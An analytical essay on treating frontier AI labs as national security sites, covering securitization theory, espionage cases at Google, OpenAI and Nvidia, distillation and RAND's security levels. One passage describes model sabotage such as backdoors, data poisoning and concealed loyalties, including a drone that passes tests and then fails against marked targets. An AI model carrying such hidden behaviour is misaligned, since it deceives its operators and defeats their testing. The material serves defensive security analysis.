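# How fear of foreign spying is turning AI labs into national security sites

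## What it means to treat AI labs as a national security matter

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains the most capable general AI models. The best-known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and most of the leading labs are in the United States. They began as technology firms and research groups that hired internationally and often published their research. Since about 2024, a growing number of officials, researchers and executives have argued that foreign states, above all China, will try to steal or sabotage what these companies build, so the companies should protect themselves as defence contractors and intelligence agencies do. Some go further and want the government to run the work itself.

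"Hardening" covers everything a lab does to resist theft, spying and sabotage, from encrypting its chips to screening its staff. Judging any such measure requires knowing what a lab holds that a state might want, and how a commercial activity comes to count as a matter of national survival. Political scientists have a theory of how that happens.

### What a lab holds

Training a model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model performs well. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the US research institute RAND, defines weights as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities. In practice, the weights are a file, and anyone who copies it and has enough suitable chips can run the model without having paid to train it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that thieves could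 remove a stolen model's safeguards and would face none of the legal, commercial or reputational pressures that restrain its developer.

Labs also hold algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods that let them train better models. RAND estimates that better algorithms roughly triple "effective compute" each year, meaning the same chips can do work that would have taken three times as many a year earlier. These methods are harder to guard than weights. According to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, they sit in source code, documents, messages, experimental systems and people's heads, and some can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. They may also be more valuable to a thief over time, because they help in building new models after the stolen weights are outdated.

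Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, named the same two assets in *Lock Down the Labs*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft on defending a lab against the most capable states, adds a model's inputs, including training data, because an attacker who can alter them can corrupt the model. It also adds the model's outputs, because a rival with enough of them can train an imitation, a technique known as distillation. A lab's plans belong on the list as well, because a state that knows which model comes next, on what hardware and under whose direction knows what to target.

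### Theft and sabotage

Security engineers sort harms by whether they damage a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. Theft breaches confidentiality because somebody else now has the model too, even though the owner keeps it. Sabotage damages integrity or availability, so the owner's model works badly, works for someone else or stops working.

*AI Integrity* (2026) divides tampering with a model by difficulty. The easier attacks make it less capable, less reliable or more expensive to run. The harder ones give it a systematic bias, a backdoor (hidden behaviour triggered by a particular signal) or a concealed loyalty to someone other than its operator. The paper's military example is a drone that passes every test but then fails to engage any target carrying the enemy's markers.

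A lab protected against theft may still be vulnerable to sabotage. Thiergart and colleagues propose a physical limit on how much data can leave the systems that hold the weights, so that a thief who beat the other defences still could not get the file out. That limit does not stop poisoned data from coming in. They require automated screening and human review of incoming data, but concede that reliably detecting poisoned data is an unsolved research problem.

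US law now covers both theft and sabotage, though a little unevenly. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025), a provision of the annual defence act, requires the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, to write guidance for defending AI. The clause that creates this task mentions only "technology theft", but sabotage appears later among the vulnerabilities that the NSA must identify.

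### How an issue becomes a matter of security

In the 1990s, a group of scholars at the Copenhagen Peace Research Institute joined a debate over what "security" should cover. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the group's answer in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). They asked how an issue comes to be treated as a threat, a process they called securitization, and left aside the question of which threats are real.

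Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), a short guide to securitization theory, explains that an issue can be outside politics, within politics or securitized. Issues within politics are handled through debate, budgets and compromise under the usual rules. A securitized issue is handled outside those rules because someone has persuaded others that survival is at stake. In the guide's example, traffic kills far more people each year than terrorism, yet societies take road deaths as given, while governments have used terrorism to justify mass surveillance, the suspension of civil rights and war.

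The process starts when a speaker, usually someone with authority, declares that something is under threat. Theorists call the threatened thing the "referent object". It is most often the state, but it can be an industry, a species or all of humanity. The declaration is only a "securitizing move" until an audience accepts it, and the audience may reject it. If the audience accepts it, exceptional measures become legitimate.

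*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) points out that securitizing an issue means persuasively portraying it as a threat to a state's survival, which does not imply that it is one. It also does not imply that the threat is imaginary, so the theory does not debunk the fear of foreign spying. The evidence about spying has to settle whether that danger is real.

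### Three tests

The theory supplies three questions to put to any proposal for hardening a lab.

People can support the same security measure for different reasons, so it matters who is calling AI labs a national security matter and what they say is in danger. Some want model weights guarded so that the United States stays ahead of China, and they may be content to give US agencies unrestricted access. Others want the weights guarded so that nobody, including Americans, can misuse a dangerous model, which gives them reason to object to that access.

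The original theory of securitization is vague about who must accept a claim that something is a security threat, as Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka observe in *‘Securitization’ revisited*. A claim may have several audiences, and they advise looking for the "enabling audience", whose agreement empowers someone to act. They also separate moral support from a formal mandate. Their example, taken from the political scientist Paul Roe, is Tony Blair, who in 2003 failed to win over the British public on invading Iraq but got the vote he needed in Parliament. With AI labs the enabling audience may be smaller still. A company needs only its management's agreement to make a new rule about which employees may enter a building, while a new criminal law needs a legislature.

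*Which ordinary rules does the measure set aside?* The theory's founders wavered on whether any rules must actually be broken. Floyd (2016), in *Extraordinary or Ordinary Emergency Measures*, shows that one passage of the 1998 book makes "breaking free of rules" part of the definition, while another requires only that someone argue for an existential threat strongly enough to legitimize such a break. Modern democracies seldom suspend the law outright. For them, Floyd counts a measure as exceptional when the state passes new laws to deal with the threat, grants emergency powers, or uses its existing security apparatus on an issue that apparatus has not handled before.

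Whether the NSA provision counts as exceptional depends on the standard used. It looks exceptional on Floyd's list because it is a new law that directs an intelligence agency to work on a fairly new problem. On the stricter reading, which requires rules to be broken, very little has happened, because the provision calls for guidance and makes collaboration with companies voluntary.

Securitization theory is hard to apply to private companies. Floyd admits that it is harder to say what counts as exceptional when the actor is not a state, and relies on what most reasonable people would agree is exceptional, given the harm or violence involved. A lab that searches its employees' bags or stops publishing its methods may break no law but still abandon norms that its staff and outsiders relied on. Floyd would also drop the audience from the theory. For her, securitization has succeeded once an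 actor declares a threat, acts differently and justifies the change by that threat. This is a useful correction for cases where a lab changes its conduct without outside agreement.

### How American institutions talk about AI

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells applied this theory to AI in the United States. They collected 25 "speech acts", meaning official documents and public statements from people or bodies with enough standing to shape debate. These came from US government institutions, technical and scientific organisations, and the press (CNN and *The New York Times*). They labelled passages with thirty codes, such as "risk", "adversary" and "regulation". They took some codes from the theory and added others after a first reading. Then they counted how often each code appeared and which ones appeared together.

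A study of 25 texts found two ways of speaking about AI as a security issue. Threat-based language names an adversary, stresses urgency and justifies exceptional measures, including secrecy. Risk-based language describes conditions that might lead to harm and calls for precautions, usually through familiar kinds of regulation. Two of the texts used neither and treated AI as an ordinary political issue. The study does not report how the other 23 divide between threat and risk.

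The sharpest contrast is between two official documents. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, "regulation" accounts for 20.32% of all codings and "militarization" for 1.60%. In the 2019 interim report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the president, "regulation" accounts for 3.34% and "militarization" for 10.67%, and the report mentions China 696 times. Some of that gap must come from the type of document, since an order that tells agencies to regulate will say a lot about regulation whatever its author fears.

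The counts across the whole collection are better evidence. "Risk" appears about three times as often as "threat" (1,135 codings against 383), so one would expect any other code to appear alongside "risk" about three times as often as alongside "threat". The ratio is much higher for "regulation" (66 to 7) and lower for "security" (145 to 90). Talk of regulation does seem to go with talk of risk. But the numbers are small, and the collection stops in 2024, before much of the current push to tighten security at labs.

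Government bodies mostly described the nation as under threat, while most technical and scientific organisations described humanity as under threat. The paper follows Buzan and Wæver in calling the second framing macrosecuritization. It treats Aschenbrenner's essay as an exception because the essay presents the United States, standing for the "free world", as threatened by rivals such as China.

The paper prefers risk-based language and warns that national rivalry can wreck cooperation, but it says rivalry might do some good in protecting model weights. If the US government secured its labs to keep models from China, it would also keep them from criminals and terrorists. The paper considers it normal politics to make developers report their training runs and test results, as the drug and aviation industries have similar duties. It says that a regime in which the state registers, monitors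 and controls every AI system above a certain capability would probably need securitization first.

### The labs' own claims

The labs also use this language themselves. In *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, an opinion piece for *Palladium Magazine*, Werner (2024) describes a shift in their messaging over the preceding two years, from benefits for all humanity towards a contest between nations. Her main example is an article in *The Washington Post* by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Altman warned that if China led in AI, it would force companies to hand over user data and would build new tools for spying and cyberattack. He also called for heavy investment in AI infrastructure through partnerships between government and business.

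AI companies have fairly obvious self-interested reasons to emphasize the threat from China. Werner argues that fear of China is almost the only thing that wins support from both US parties for public money. It also helps a company encourage regulation it likes and fend off regulation it doesn't, and it makes a firm such as OpenAI look like the government's natural partner. But she also finds in the early writings of Altman and of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, a deep conviction that AI is winner-take-all and that the great danger is an adversary winning. She shares the belief that AI is too powerful to let rivals gain the advantage.

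Both readings can be true of the same person, and Werner has no inside evidence to tell them apart. The burdens companies accept are a better guide to their sincerity than their statements. Thiergart and colleagues thank the security chief of OpenAI and the deputy security chief of Anthropic, among others, for help with a draft that would cut a lab's most sensitive work off from outside networks, making research there slower and more expensive. Their help is only weak evidence of sincerity, because the acknowledgements say that contributors do not necessarily endorse the contents, and the draft binds no one. A company that tells Washington it is building a decisive weapon also runs a risk, because the government may believe it and take over its work. Werner recalls that when the US government took over American physics for the Manhattan Project and the Cold War, it told many physicists to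 get in line or get out of the way.

### Classification, clearance and need-to-know

Classification is a government's decision to protect information because its disclosure would harm national security. The United States uses three levels, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, based on how serious the harm would be. Some material also carries the label "sensitive compartmented information", which restricts it to approved people in specially approved rooms. In general, the system covers information that the government owns, produces or controls, so a model that a company trains with its own money is not classified merely because it is powerful. Thiergart and colleagues get round this by borrowing the building rules for those rooms and replacing "Classified Information" with "SL5-protected information".

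A security clearance is a government's decision that a person may see classified information, made after an investigation into matters such as their finances, conduct and foreign ties. A company that wants to hold or work on such information needs its own facility clearance. A lab can screen its employees but cannot grant them a government clearance, so *AI Security Priorities* (2026), an agenda for the field, discusses "clearance-like" mechanisms as an alternative.

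Under the need-to-know rule, even someone with the highest clearance may open a file only if their job requires it. Organisations enforce the rule through compartmentation, dividing information so that each person sees only a part. A lab might give only one team access to the systems that hold the weights, which limits what a single spy or careless employee can give away. But researchers also see less of each other's work, so they spot fewer of each other's mistakes. The rule also excludes outside auditors and journalists by default.

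### A short chronology

- May 2024: RAND publishes *Securing AI Model Weights*, as RAND's *One Way to Make AI More Secure* (2024) announced.
- June 2024: Aschenbrenner publishes *Situational Awareness*.
- November 2024: The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommends a programme on the model of the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence.
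- December 2024: Congress gives the NSA's AI Security Center, in the words of Lawfare, "statutory footing".
- March 2025: Engineers and security strategists found the SL5 Task Force.
- December 2025: Section 6601 becomes law.
- March 2026: The SL5 Task Force issues its draft standard.
- June 2026: A US executive order creates the category of "covered frontier model".
- October 2026: The White House creates the Super Intelligence Force.

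## What is known about foreign spying on AI labs

Securitization theory explains how people come to treat spying as a threat to national survival, but it doesn't show how much spying there is. The evidence on the amount of spying is a mixture of court findings, accusations, newspaper stories and guesses, and people who argue about AI security often don't distinguish between them.

This section uses four labels for claims about spying. "Proved" means that a court has accepted the claim and the finding still stands. "Charged" means that prosecutors have accused someone but have not yet proved the accusation at trial. "Reported" claims rest on the word of journalists, companies or unnamed officials, and "inferred" claims are conclusions drawn from motive, opportunity and past conduct. A single case can carry several labels, since a court may find that a man stole files without finding that he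 stole them for a government.

| Case | Loss | Alleged link to a state | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linwei Ding, Google | Files on AI chips and data-centre software | Intent to benefit China | Theft proved; judge overturned the espionage convictions |
| OpenAI messaging breach, 2023 | Details from staff discussions | None; OpenAI blamed a private individual | Reported |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Unauthorized use of a restricted model | None established | Reported |
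| Abdulrahman Alfozan, OpenAI | Alleged recordings of meetings | Contact with a Saudi royal | Charged with intercepting conversations; pleaded not guilty |
| Nvidia, November 2026 | Nothing established | Suspected recruit of Chinese intelligence | Reported; China denies it |

### The Google engineer

Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal cloud account, according to the Justice Department press release *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Prosecutors said he copied documents into Apple's Notes app and uploaded them as PDFs, Bloomberg Government reported in *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026).

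The files Ding took described Google's custom AI chips, the network cards that connect them and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. So the best-documented theft from a leading AI developer involved knowledge of how to build the machines that train models, not model weights.

US prosecutors can charge this kind of theft as theft of trade secrets, which carries up to ten years in prison per count, as economic espionage, which carries up to fifteen, or as both. To prove economic espionage, they must also show that the thief knew or intended that a foreign government would benefit. The first indictment, in March 2024, charged Ding only with theft of trade secrets. Prosecutors added the espionage counts eleven months later, and the Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National In Relation To Alleged Plan To Steal* announced seven counts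 of each offence.

Prosecutors relied heavily on Ding's business plans to connect him with Beijing. While still at Google, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and founded another. He cited China's national AI policies in pitches to investors. In late 2023 he applied to a government-sponsored "talent plan" in Shanghai and wrote that he would help bring China's computing infrastructure up to the international level. Prosecutors also argued that he meant to help two entities controlled by the Chinese government. In January 2026 the jury deliberated for three hours and convicted him on all fourteen counts.

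In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven of Ding's espionage convictions but left the theft convictions in place, as Reuters reported in *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). In reasoning quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, he held that no rational jury could be sure that Ding knew or intended, between May 2022 and April 2023, that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The talent-plan application came months after that period, so it is probably better evidence of what Ding later hoped to do with the files than of why he took them.

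In his ruling partially acquitting Ding, Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. But at sentencing in September he called it a "systematic, brazen effort" and gave Ding just under a year in prison. Ding is appealing. The State Department has also sanctioned his business network, as MLex reported in *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

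Officials had described the case in much stronger terms. In January Roman Rozhavsky of the FBI said that Ding stole the secrets "on behalf of China's government" and announced the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges. The judge has since thrown out that conviction, but in October a *Wall Street Journal* article, which Mint republished, still described Ding as convicted of giving the material to China. Ding's lawyer had told the jury that Ding never used, transferred or tried to sell the files.

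The defence also claimed that more than 160,000 Google employees and contractors could open many of the documents. The jury was not persuaded that such wide access ended the documents' legal protection as trade secrets. If the number is right, a foreign intelligence service would not have needed to recruit anyone very senior to obtain many of them.

### Two breaches with no state behind them, so far as is known

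In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details from a forum where employees discussed the company's newest technology. *The New York Times*, which revealed the breach in July 2024, reported that the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told the staff and the board in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

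They may have been right, but the company alone judged a question that intelligence agencies often find difficult, and it had an obvious interest in the answer. Staff discussions can also contain much of what a rival wants, including algorithmic secrets.

In the April 2026 incident at Anthropic, people without authorization gained access through a contractor to Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company had released only to selected organisations. This kind of access lets a person use the model without obtaining its weights. It ends when the company closes the account, which would not stop someone who had copied the weights. The incident is evidence of a weak point at a supplier, but it is not enough on its own to establish foreign espionage.

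### The recorder in the conference room

On 30 September 2026 OpenAI's security staff found a thumb-sized recorder behind a television in a San Francisco conference room. Someone had wrapped it in toilet paper and plugged it into the television. Executives used the room for leadership meetings and briefings with government officials. On 9 October the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer whom OpenAI had hired in July 2025.

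The criminal complaint against Alfozan, which the Los Angeles Times summarised in *Here's what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026), relies on circumstantial evidence. The room had no camera in late September, so there is no film of anyone planting the device. Other cameras recorded him nearby, and prosecutors say he had no authority to enter the room. He had asked a workplace tool where the company's leaders met and where they met outside partners. Someone using a chatbot account associated with his wife had asked how to capture audio and encrypt a memory card. OpenAI then put a camera in the room, and prosecutors say it filmed Alfozan checking behind the television. The device's main component was a microcontroller that Amazon listed for $24.

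OpenAI recovered no files from the recorder's memory card and said it had no indication that Alfozan had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data. Prosecutors later said at a November hearing that investigators had found 540 recordings on one of his devices, dozens of them of OpenAI meetings, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. If that holds up at trial, the information was taken from conversations, and encrypting the weights would not have prevented it.

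The allegation of a link to a state rests mostly on an 18 October filing in which prosecutors argued against bail, reported in The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*. The prosecutors said that Alfozan was in frequent contact with an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family, who had tried several times to recruit him for an AI initiative in Saudi Arabia. They also said that his wife and baby left the country the day after his arrest, on tickets paid for by a Saudi military official. UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*, which relays reporting by *Fortune*, adds that investigators found that he had accessed a folder called "Saudi Gov Docs" and searched for OpenAI's meetings with a Saudi ministry and with Humain, the kingdom's state AI company.

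All of this is consistent with either working for a government or seeking an advantage in his next job. Prosecutors wrote that he might have wanted to enrich himself, to aid a foreign government, or both.

Prosecutors charged Alfozan with one offence, intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. His lawyer, William Pernik, stressed from the start that the charge came under a federal recording statute and that the government had not accused Alfozan of acting as a foreign agent. Pernik also said that Alfozan had booked his own flight to Saudi Arabia in advance and was due for a US naturalisation interview on 6 November.

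In mid-November prosecutors conceded that they knew of no evidence that Alfozan had spied, stolen trade secrets or worked for a foreign state, The Times of Israel reported. A week later Judge Alex Tse released him on a $1 million bond, saying "there is no spy story that we are talking about right now". At the same hearing a prosecutor said that investigators had found trade-secret material on Alfozan's computer. That does not quite contradict the earlier statement, because an engineer can have his employer's secrets on a computer without having stolen them. The government had also warned in October that more serious charges might follow.

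Senior officials commented on the case before any of this. Kash Patel, the FBI director, said the device was meant to capture discussions of OpenAI's superintelligence technology, according to *‘No spy story’* in Hindustan Times. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, said the case underscored why winning the "super intelligence race" was a matter of national security. He was more careful in a later television interview. Asianet Newsable reported that he called state-sponsored espionage a reality and cited the bugging as a sign of how far people will go, but did not say that a state was behind it.

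Saudi officials have recruited inside a San Francisco technology company before. In 2022 a jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, of spying for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors said he had passed on private information about critics of the kingdom for hundreds of thousands of dollars. The case makes a Saudi operation at OpenAI easier to believe, but it is not evidence about what Alfozan did.

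### The Nvidia affair

Nvidia designs the chips that most leading AI labs depend on, but it is not a frontier lab itself. Its case matters here because it has become a standard example in arguments about spying on AI and rests on evidence that nobody outside government can inspect.

In the spring of 2026 a memo circulated among senior Trump administration officials. *China's top spy agency recruited woman who targeted Nvidia's Jensen Huang*, by Barnes, Mickle and colleagues, reports that the memo cited intelligence that a Chinese businesswoman close to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, was working for China's Ministry of State Security. The woman, Alice Huang (no relation), had been an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips for data centres in South-east Asia. The reporters' sources said that her tasks were to learn about American AI chips and potentially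 to influence Nvidia to press for its most advanced chips to be available in China.

*The Wall Street Journal* went further, reporting that US officials had concluded in 2025 that she passed information to Beijing. It also said that Singapore and Taiwan had investigated her. According to Mint's *Who is Alice Huang*, Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs replied that it had not investigated her alleged intelligence ties, though it confirmed an inquiry into Megaspeed. Intelligence assessments can be distorted before they reach a newspaper, and a government that ought to know disputes at least one part of this story.

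It is unclear what she obtained, if anything. Nvidia said regional customers like Megaspeed receive ordinary business information and no sensitive trade secrets, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang may have been the target of a spy*. US officials do not believe Jensen Huang knew of any intelligence work. On 8 November he told employees he had been unfaithful to his wife, but did not name the other person. The board opened an independent inquiry and said it had no reason to think trade secrets or national security had been compromised, according to Outlook India's *Jensen Huang Row*. China's foreign ministry called the allegations a smear.

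The scandal nevertheless cost him his job, as Ma (2026) recounts in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*, an article on AI companies hiring former spies. Officials had watched Alice Huang because of the suspicion, but no court had tested it. Her second alleged task did not involve theft, and a company that guarded every file could still have a chief executive whom a foreign government had found a way to influence.

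### "Almost certainly" penetrated

The boldest claim about spying on the labs comes from Gladstone AI, a US firm that works on AI and national security. The firm's paper *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) says that all American frontier labs are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", referring to the Chinese Communist Party. A footnote adds that other powers have probably penetrated them too. The paper makes the claim while setting out how the government might run and secure its own superintelligence project.

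They spent a year on the work and interviewed more than 100 people, including lab researchers and executives, intelligence professionals and former operators of state hacking campaigns. Some of those people would know things that never reach the press, but the testimony they quote mostly shows what insiders believe. One researcher described a running joke that his employer was "the leading Chinese AI lab" because spies had probably taken everything. A former OpenAI researcher said the company's leaders know China has probably penetrated the company, but he warned that he was guessing at their thinking and had no direct knowledge of it.

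Lab insiders told Harris and Harris, during an earlier investigation that ended in early 2024, that state actors were regularly stealing leading models' weights. If true, this would matter more than all the other cases in this section combined. But Harris and Harris don't name the insiders or say which models were stolen, when, how or by whom, so nobody else can check the claim. The insiders' anonymity is understandable, since some labs had reportedly discouraged staff from raising security concerns. It is also hard to know whether the insiders had seen evidence of theft or had inferred it from poor security.

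The public incidents cited in the paper's footnotes make it very likely that China wants to get into the labs and can break into well-defended American companies, but they do not show that a Chinese agent or Chinese malware is inside every lab. A Chinese hacking group sent deceptive emails to OpenAI employees, which shows an attempt. Chinese state-backed hackers obtained a Microsoft cryptographic key and used it to read customers' cloud data, which shows ability. The footnotes also cite the Ding case, but a judge has since removed the part that involved the Chinese government.

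Whether a lab is "almost certainly" penetrated depends on what "penetrated" means. Suppose it means only that at least one employee passes information to China. If each of a lab's *n* employees has an independent probability *p* of doing so, the chance of at least one source is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With 3,000 employees and *p* at one in 1,000, that chance is about 95%, so "almost certainly" sounds reasonable. But with *p* at one in 100,000 it is about 3%, and nobody has published evidence that would settle which figure is closer. If "penetrated" means that China can copy a lab's weights when it likes, the presence of one source is far from enough to establish it.

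Several discoveries would confirm a strong version of the claim. Investigators could find malware on a lab's systems, with records of data leaving for servers that a Chinese intelligence service is known to use. A defector or an intercepted message could reveal details that only someone inside a lab would have. Or a copy of an unreleased American model could turn up in China, recognisable from its exact parameters or a marker its developer had hidden in it. The US government may already hold such evidence, but until some of it becomes public, the claim that all the labs are penetrated is an inference. A weaker form of the claim is plausible, but the evidence Harris and Harris present doesn't justify "almost certainly".

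### Why the number of known cases settles so little

Despite years of warnings, no court has upheld a finding that anyone spied on a frontier AI lab for a foreign state. This does not rule out such spying, because good spies do not get caught.

The number of publicly known spying cases depends on how many operations there are, how often they are detected, and how often detected operations become public. If the public knew of three cases, there could have been six operations, half of which became public, or 300, of which one in a hundred did. The count therefore gives no reason to prefer the view that spying is rare over the view that it is everywhere. It mainly rules out the possibility that there are a great many operations and detection is excellent.

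The known cases suggest that *d* is low even for careless people. Ding copied files for about a year, and prosecutors say he had a former intern swipe his badge at the office while he was abroad. Google locked him out only in late 2023, after learning that he had publicly presented his start-up to investors in China, which a professional would not have done. Whoever planted the recorder at OpenAI used a cheap part and left it where security staff found it within days. We would expect to see cases like these if only careless people get caught, so they are a poor guide to how a capable intelligence service works.

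The public record is also incomplete because companies and governments do not disclose every case they know of. OpenAI kept its 2023 breach from the public for more than a year. Companies want to reassure customers and investors, and governments have their own reasons for silence. US officials were watching Alice Huang for over a year but had reportedly not warned Jensen Huang, perhaps because a warning might have alerted her.

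None of this justifies guessing how many spies there are. After Alfozan's arrest, Randy Watt, whose firm sells security assessments, said that "catching one guy means there are half a dozen out there". He may be right, but one arrest isn't enough evidence for that ratio. OpenAI's staff training includes a story about a spy who brings a child to a playground and befriends an employee there to ask about work. The story is useful for teaching caution, but it would be a similar mistake to treat it as a documented operation.

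Better evidence would have to come from testing how well labs detect theft. A lab could hire a team to stage harmless thefts without telling its security staff, then count how many the staff catch. If they caught two in twenty, a record of no known thefts would mean very little, but if they caught eighteen, it would be fairly reassuring, at least about the kinds of theft tested.

Another way to estimate the total number of leaks is to borrow a method from biologists, who estimate the number of animals in a forest by trapping twice and counting how many they catch both times. If a company had found ten leaks, the FBI had separately found eight, and four were on both lists, the estimated total would be 10 × 8 ÷ 4, or twenty. This works only if the two searches are independent, and they rarely are, because companies hand their cases to the FBI. Both sides would also have to share figures that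 they have good reasons to keep secret.

### Sabotage

There is even less evidence of sabotage. None of the five cases involves anyone corrupting a model, poisoning training data or disabling a data centre for a foreign government. Harris and Harris argue that the danger is urgent by describing what China could do. Much of the equipment in American data centres comes from Chinese manufacturers, who could build in ways to spy on or disable it. National security professionals also gave them a scenario in which China watches a US lab approach superintelligence, steals what it needs and then slows the lab down by deniable means. This scenario is a forecast, and nobody has claimed that it has already happened.

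In April 2026 federal prosecutors charged Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, after he allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of an AI company's chief executive and tried to set fire to a related business. The Justice Department's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) lists two charges, attempted destruction of property by explosives and possession of an unregistered firearm. Neither charge involves acting for a foreign state. The case is a reason for better guards and fences, but it is not evidence of espionage.

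There is no public evidence of sabotage, but this should reassure people even less than the lack of known theft. A thief has to move data out, which can leave records, while sabotage can look like an ordinary failure. Large training runs often break down, and an engineer who finds a damaging bug will usually assume that a colleague made a mistake. In the arithmetic above, *d* for subtle sabotage could be close to zero, so the absence of evidence is worth little.

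### Distillation

A Chinese model that suddenly gains an ability only an American model had before might be another indirect sign of spying. But its developer could have distilled the American model, which doesn't require stealing anything from inside a lab.

Distillation means training one model, called the student, on the outputs of another, called the teacher. The procedure is simple enough:

1. The rival writes a large number of prompts covering the skills it wants, such as programming or mathematics.
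2. It sends them to the teacher through ordinary customer accounts and stores the answers.
3. It trains its own model to produce similar answers to the same prompts.

In the last step, the rival adjusts the student's parameters θ to make the teacher's answers more probable. Training lowers the sum of −log *p*<sub>θ</sub>(*y* | *x*) over all the stored pairs, where *x* is a prompt and *y* is the teacher's answer. When Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues popularised the technique in 2015, the student could also learn from the probabilities the teacher assigned to every possible answer, which contain much more information than the answer alone. An outsider usually gets only text, but that is often enough if there is plenty of it, especially if it includes the teacher's reasoning.

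Labs say that rivals do this on a large scale. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. This is a company's accusation against its competitors, so it belongs under "reported". But it includes dates, names and quantities, which is more detail than the public has about any theft of model weights.

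Hardening a lab against intrusion does not stop distillation. Guards, vetted staff and isolated networks protect the model's weights, but a distiller collects the model's answers through the same service as paying customers. Even a strict limit on how much data can leave the lab has to allow for those answers, because they are what the company sells.

A lab can make distillation harder by checking who its customers are, capping how much each account uses, looking for suspicious patterns of prompts and hiding the model's reasoning. These measures all inconvenience honest customers, and a determined rival can spread its requests over thousands of accounts or buy access through resellers. The dependable defence is to keep the best model from the public and give up the income from it.

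Distillation has limits too. The rival still needs chips and a decent model of its own to start from. The model it trains learns the skills that the prompts drew out, and may be noticeably worse at others. A rival that depends on distillation stays behind the leader because it has to wait for each new model to become available. Someone who stole the weights would have the entire model at once, even if it was unreleased, and someone who stole the training methods could use them to build the next model.

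Theft and distillation can still look much the same from outside. If a Chinese lab releases a model close to the American frontier, its engineers may have stolen something, distilled an American model, hired well or done good research, and they probably did some combination of these. American officials who treat every such release as proof of spying will sometimes spend heavily on preventing theft when the lab had instead distilled a model through ordinary access.

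## What security against a hostile state would require

How much a lab must spend to prevent theft depends mostly on whom it wants to keep out. Ordinary passwords and locks stop most amateurs, but a major intelligence agency can bribe an employee, tamper with equipment before it arrives or pick up the faint radio signals that computers give off. RAND (2024) defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, according to the attacker each should defeat.

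### Five levels for five kinds of attacker

The researchers interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and senior staff from frontier labs. They listed 38 ways of stealing model weights, from guessing a password to a military takeover, and asked the experts how feasible each one was for five classes of attacker. They assigned each defence to the security level for the weakest class of attacker that could realistically carry out the attack it blocks. Eight of the 38 attacks are probably beyond criminals but within reach of states, so a company that has only worried about criminals may have no defence against them.

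| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and skilled hackers attacking at random | Two-step login, antivirus software, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attacks | Weights only on servers, hardware security keys, an outside penetration test |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Interfaces that make copying hard, an insider-threat programme |
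| SL4 | Standard operations by leading intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on output, integrity tests for employees |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone |

A lab gets much of SL1 by using modern computers and a reputable cloud provider. SL2 mostly means applying the industry's best practices everywhere, with no forgotten server or unpatched laptop.

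SL3 is the lowest level that covers insiders. At SL2, an employee who logs in normally may still be able to steal the weights, and RAND counts insiders among the biggest risks at that level. Linwei Ding was a Google employee, so a lab would need at least SL3 to claim that it had planned for someone like him. At SL3 the lab also assumes that an outside attacker may have studied its systems for longer than the people who built them, so it reduces the "attack surface", the places where someone could try to get in.

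The attackers at SL4 are institutions that can run such operations more than 100 times a year. They may hold many "zero-days", flaws that a product's maker has not discovered or fixed. The lab therefore stops trusting software to enforce its most important rules and builds them into hardware. In confidential computing, for example, data stays encrypted except inside a protected part of the processor, so even someone who controls the rest of the machine cannot read it. The lab also vets its investors, because a foreign government could use a stake in the company to press for access.

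RAND describes the top level, SL5, more cautiously than the others. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of them.

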